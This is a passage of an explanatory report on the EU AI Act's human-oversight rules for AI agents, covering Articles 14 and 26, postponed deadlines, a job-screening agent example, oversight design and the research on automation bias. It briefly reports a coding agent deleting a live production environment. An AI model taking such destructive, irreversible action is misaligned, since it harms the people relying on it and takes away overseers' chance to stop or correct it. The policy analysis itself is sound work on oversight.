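- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

The Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but not to show that overseers resist it, so a warning on the screen might be enough. Programmers in the silent-defects experiment left most of the defects in place despite a warning about the automated checks. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Providers cannot see some of that context, such as how long the queue is in a customer's office.

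Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Article 26 does not define support, which could include breaks and a manageable workload. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, describes deployers' obligations to implement oversight measures as minimal.

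Under Article 14(5), if a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks should stop the second person from simply following the first. But EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, border control, migration and asylum, where a false match can do the most harm, if it considers the rule disproportionate.

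### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them, and an agent built on a language model counts as an AI system. *What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026) sets out to rethink the Act's definition of an AI system.

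Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, employment, migration and access to essential services. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, contrasts a system that ranks job applicants, an obvious candidate for the high-risk class, with a less obvious candidate, a chatbot that answers employees' general questions.

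Most of the agents for which there is good evidence of failed oversight therefore fall outside Articles 14 and 26. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete a database. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) cites a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment. The retailer's refund agent and the bookkeeper's invoice agent would also normally fall outside these articles. The software that plans radiation treatment would probably be covered as a medical device. A self-driving car like Uber's comes under vehicle law, and Article 14 does not apply to it directly.

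An Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system is still high-risk if the person placed between it and the decision cannot in fact overturn its output. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption, so an agent that scores job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every score.

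Employers can also take on a provider's duties by accident. An employer that uses a general office agent to rank CVs may have changed the agent's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer must then normally hand over documentation and explain the system's known failures. Under the 2026 amendments, the developer does not have to do either if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system.

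### New dates, draft guidelines and missing standards

The high-risk duties should have started on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's note, calls these the first formal amendments to the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

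| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in Annex III, including those for recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent's provider may lose this exemption quickly if replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

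The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not rewrite Article 14 or 26, but it lets the Commission limit how Article 14 applies to some products if existing safety law protects people at least as well. It also softened the duty to train staff, which covers all AI systems, including coding agents. Providers and deployers originally had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

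No guidelines or standards yet settle what effective oversight means in practice. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk. They are not binding, and the Commission promises later guidelines on the duties themselves. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the consultation on the draft closed on 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. As of April, European standards bodies were still drafting prEN 18229-1, a technical standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a provider who follows it can presume that its system complies.

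### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a logistics company receives 600 applications for ten jobs. An agent reads the CVs, checks qualifications online, proposes 60 people for interview and drafts rejection emails to the other 540. A recruiter must approve the list.

| Duty | What the developer can build | What depends on the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Published error rates for different groups of applicants; a log of which documents the agent opened | A recruiter who knows the job and has time to read the log |
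| Stay aware of automation bias | A setting that hides the ranking until the recruiter has judged a sample of CVs; planted applications | Deadlines that leave room for disagreement |
| Interpret the output | A link from each score to the relevant lines of the CV | Training in what the score leaves out |
| Override | A button that restores a rejected applicant as easily as another accepts the list | Authority to use it without asking a manager |
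| Stop | A pause that also holds unsent emails | Somebody on duty who may press it |
| Assign competent, supported people | Training materials | Nearly everything else |

*Regulating AI Agents* points out that Article 14(4) assumes overseers can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse it. In this example, nobody can recall a rejection email once an applicant has read it, but the developer can have the agent hold every email for a day so that someone can halt it before it is sent.

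The choice of which applications the recruiter reviews matters more than the stop button. If she checks only the 60 proposed applicants, she will never see anyone whom the agent wrongly rejected. Reading all 540 rejections at three minutes each would take 27 hours, while reading a random sample of 60 would take three. If 5 percent of the rejections were wrong, 27 applicants would be affected, and the sample would include about three of them. The review would miss most of the errors but find enough to suggest a problem.

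*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act into questions for companies in this position, such as who is responsible for oversight and whether overseers have adequate training. These are sensible questions, but a company could answer them with documents alone. The IAPP article describes teams that treat an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A company would find it harder to say how many of the last 20 planted applications the recruiter caught.

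### Setting an agent's limits in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a person can exercise much of this oversight before the agent acts. Approving every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and reviewing the results afterwards may be too late. They propose that the person in charge write a "normative agenda", run the agent under it, inspect what happened and revise the agenda for the next round.

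An agenda has four kinds of content. For the recruitment agent, they might look like this:

- Purposes: find applicants who can run a warehouse shift.
- Authorisation boundaries: do not search social media, and do not send a rejection without approval.
- Considerations: a career break to care for a relative should not count against anyone.
- Escalation triggers: ask the recruiter about an unfamiliar foreign qualification, or if women's success rate falls well below men's.

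The last trigger addresses a failure that is hard to see in single decisions. Baum and colleagues illustrate it with a secretarial agent that declines meetings for a research leader. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them fall on students, whom she has a duty to supervise. Or suppose half of the 600 applicants are women, and the agent proposes 36 men and 24 women. Every rejection may look defensible, yet the agent has proposed 12 percent of the men and only 8 percent of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one round in ten. If three rounds gave the same result, the probability of a combined gap at least this large by chance would fall to about one in 200, so an overseer needs records from several rounds.

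Baum and colleagues match parts of their proposal to clauses of Article 14. Being able to inspect the agent's record helps people monitor the agent, a clearly written agenda helps them interpret its output, and revisable limits with automatic hand-offs help them override or stop it. They match nothing to the clause on automation bias. This omission is important because somebody still has to read the agent's records, and a tired person can skim those too. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much inspection people can do before losing vigilance, and that agendas and inspection schedules can become "oversight theatre".

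Baum and colleagues treat writing the agenda as mainly the deployer's job under Article 26, but they leave open whether it could count as a substantial modification, which would make the deployer a provider. Their account of responsibility also assumes one person in charge, and they say it would need further work to cover institutions, which include most employers. Setting limits is worthwhile despite these gaps, but the recruiter still has records to check.

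### Whether people correct biased recommendations

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have tested a situation close to the recruiter's. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair system, although their own prejudices still had an effect.

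An American experiment had similar results. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates with advice from simulated AI systems. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured candidates of one race, participants favoured them too, in up to 90 percent of cases.

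Both experiments tested people on made-up decisions, and experienced staff may do better in their own jobs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found some evidence of this among staff at an American child welfare agency who decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had made the agency's software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow these than correct scores, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval, probably because they also had the caller's account and the family's records. However, these errors were about individual cases, and someone who notices that one score looks wrong may still miss that a system treats a whole group unfairly.

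### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the promise of oversight gives governments a reason to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms they might otherwise have rejected, and shifts responsibility for the results to front-line staff.

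The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports the first criticism. The second is harder to test because we would need to know which systems governments would have rejected without the promise of oversight. Baum and colleagues cite *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* as evidence that putting a human in the loop can legitimise decisions that the person has not really controlled.

A defender of the Act can reply that it requires *effective* oversight, which most of the older policies did not. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that "reduces occurrence and severity of harms", including harms that the human overseers introduce. On that reading, if recruiters can't correct an agent's bias, the provider has not complied with Article 14. The Act also has rules on training data, accuracy and risk management, so a provider cannot use a human reviewer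 to excuse a biased agent.

This reply works only if somebody measures the effect of oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily do so. Providers of recruitment systems also assess their own compliance, without an outside body. Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. Baum and colleagues are more sympathetic but reach a similar position. They think current agents probably fail their requirements, and that organisations should defer high-risk uses that need such oversight until agents can meet them.

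### Who oversees, who gains and who takes the blame

In the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. More training in how the system works would not change those priorities. The Act offers little help with them, since Sterz and colleagues found that its text had little direct equivalent to fitting intentions, the last of their four conditions for effective oversight.

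An employer can influence those intentions by how it designs the job. Suppose the logistics company pays its recruiter a bonus for filling jobs within 30 days. Each rejected applicant she restores means another interview and a possible delay, so she has a reason to approve the agent's list unchanged. The manager who needs the new staff has the same reason, but also knows best what the job requires. The company could have the manager write the criteria and have a recruiter from another department, who gets no bonus for speed, check the rejections.

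Rewarding overrides would only encourage the overseer to restore people at random. Paying her for the hours she spends checking, whatever she finds, would be better. Accepting and overriding should also take similar effort, because a company that requires a written reason for an override but only one click for an approval makes approval easier.

The overseer may also be there, in effect, to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, a person who had little control over it bears the legal and moral responsibility, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

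The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. An attentive driver could have prevented the crash, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but Uber had given her a job in which inattention was predictable.

The Act's fines apply to providers and deployers, which gives companies some reason to do more than name someone to oversee the agent. But the Act does not stop an employer from disciplining a recruiter who misses the agent's mistakes. Baum and colleagues suggest separating blame from what they call answerability. Under their proposal, whoever sets an agent's limits owes affected people an explanation even if nobody was at fault, and blame follows only if there is no good justification or excuse. A rejected applicant could then demand an explanation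 of the decision without proof that the recruiter was careless. To be fair to the recruiter, the company should answer for the queue, the bonus and the choice of agent, since she controls none of them.

### Singapore's framework for agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, asks organisations to assess and limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. Limiting risks includes restricting an agent's tools, data access and autonomy, much as Baum and colleagues propose. The framework also recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action, and regular checks on whether that oversight still works.

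| | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, with fines | Voluntary |
| Agents covered by its oversight measures | Those in high-risk uses | Agents in general |
| Main test for human involvement | Whether people can oversee the system effectively | Whether an action is significant enough to need approval |

Singapore's approach suits a coding agent better, because the danger depends on what the agent is about to do, not on the industry that uses it. An agent needs a checkpoint before it deletes a live database, even if it isn't high-risk under European law. Checkpoints are weaker protection with the recruitment agent, because many small, reversible rankings can add up to discrimination even when none of them seems to need approval. A company that uses both agents could follow Singapore's advice on checkpoints for both, and test the recruiter's hit rate before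 December 2027.
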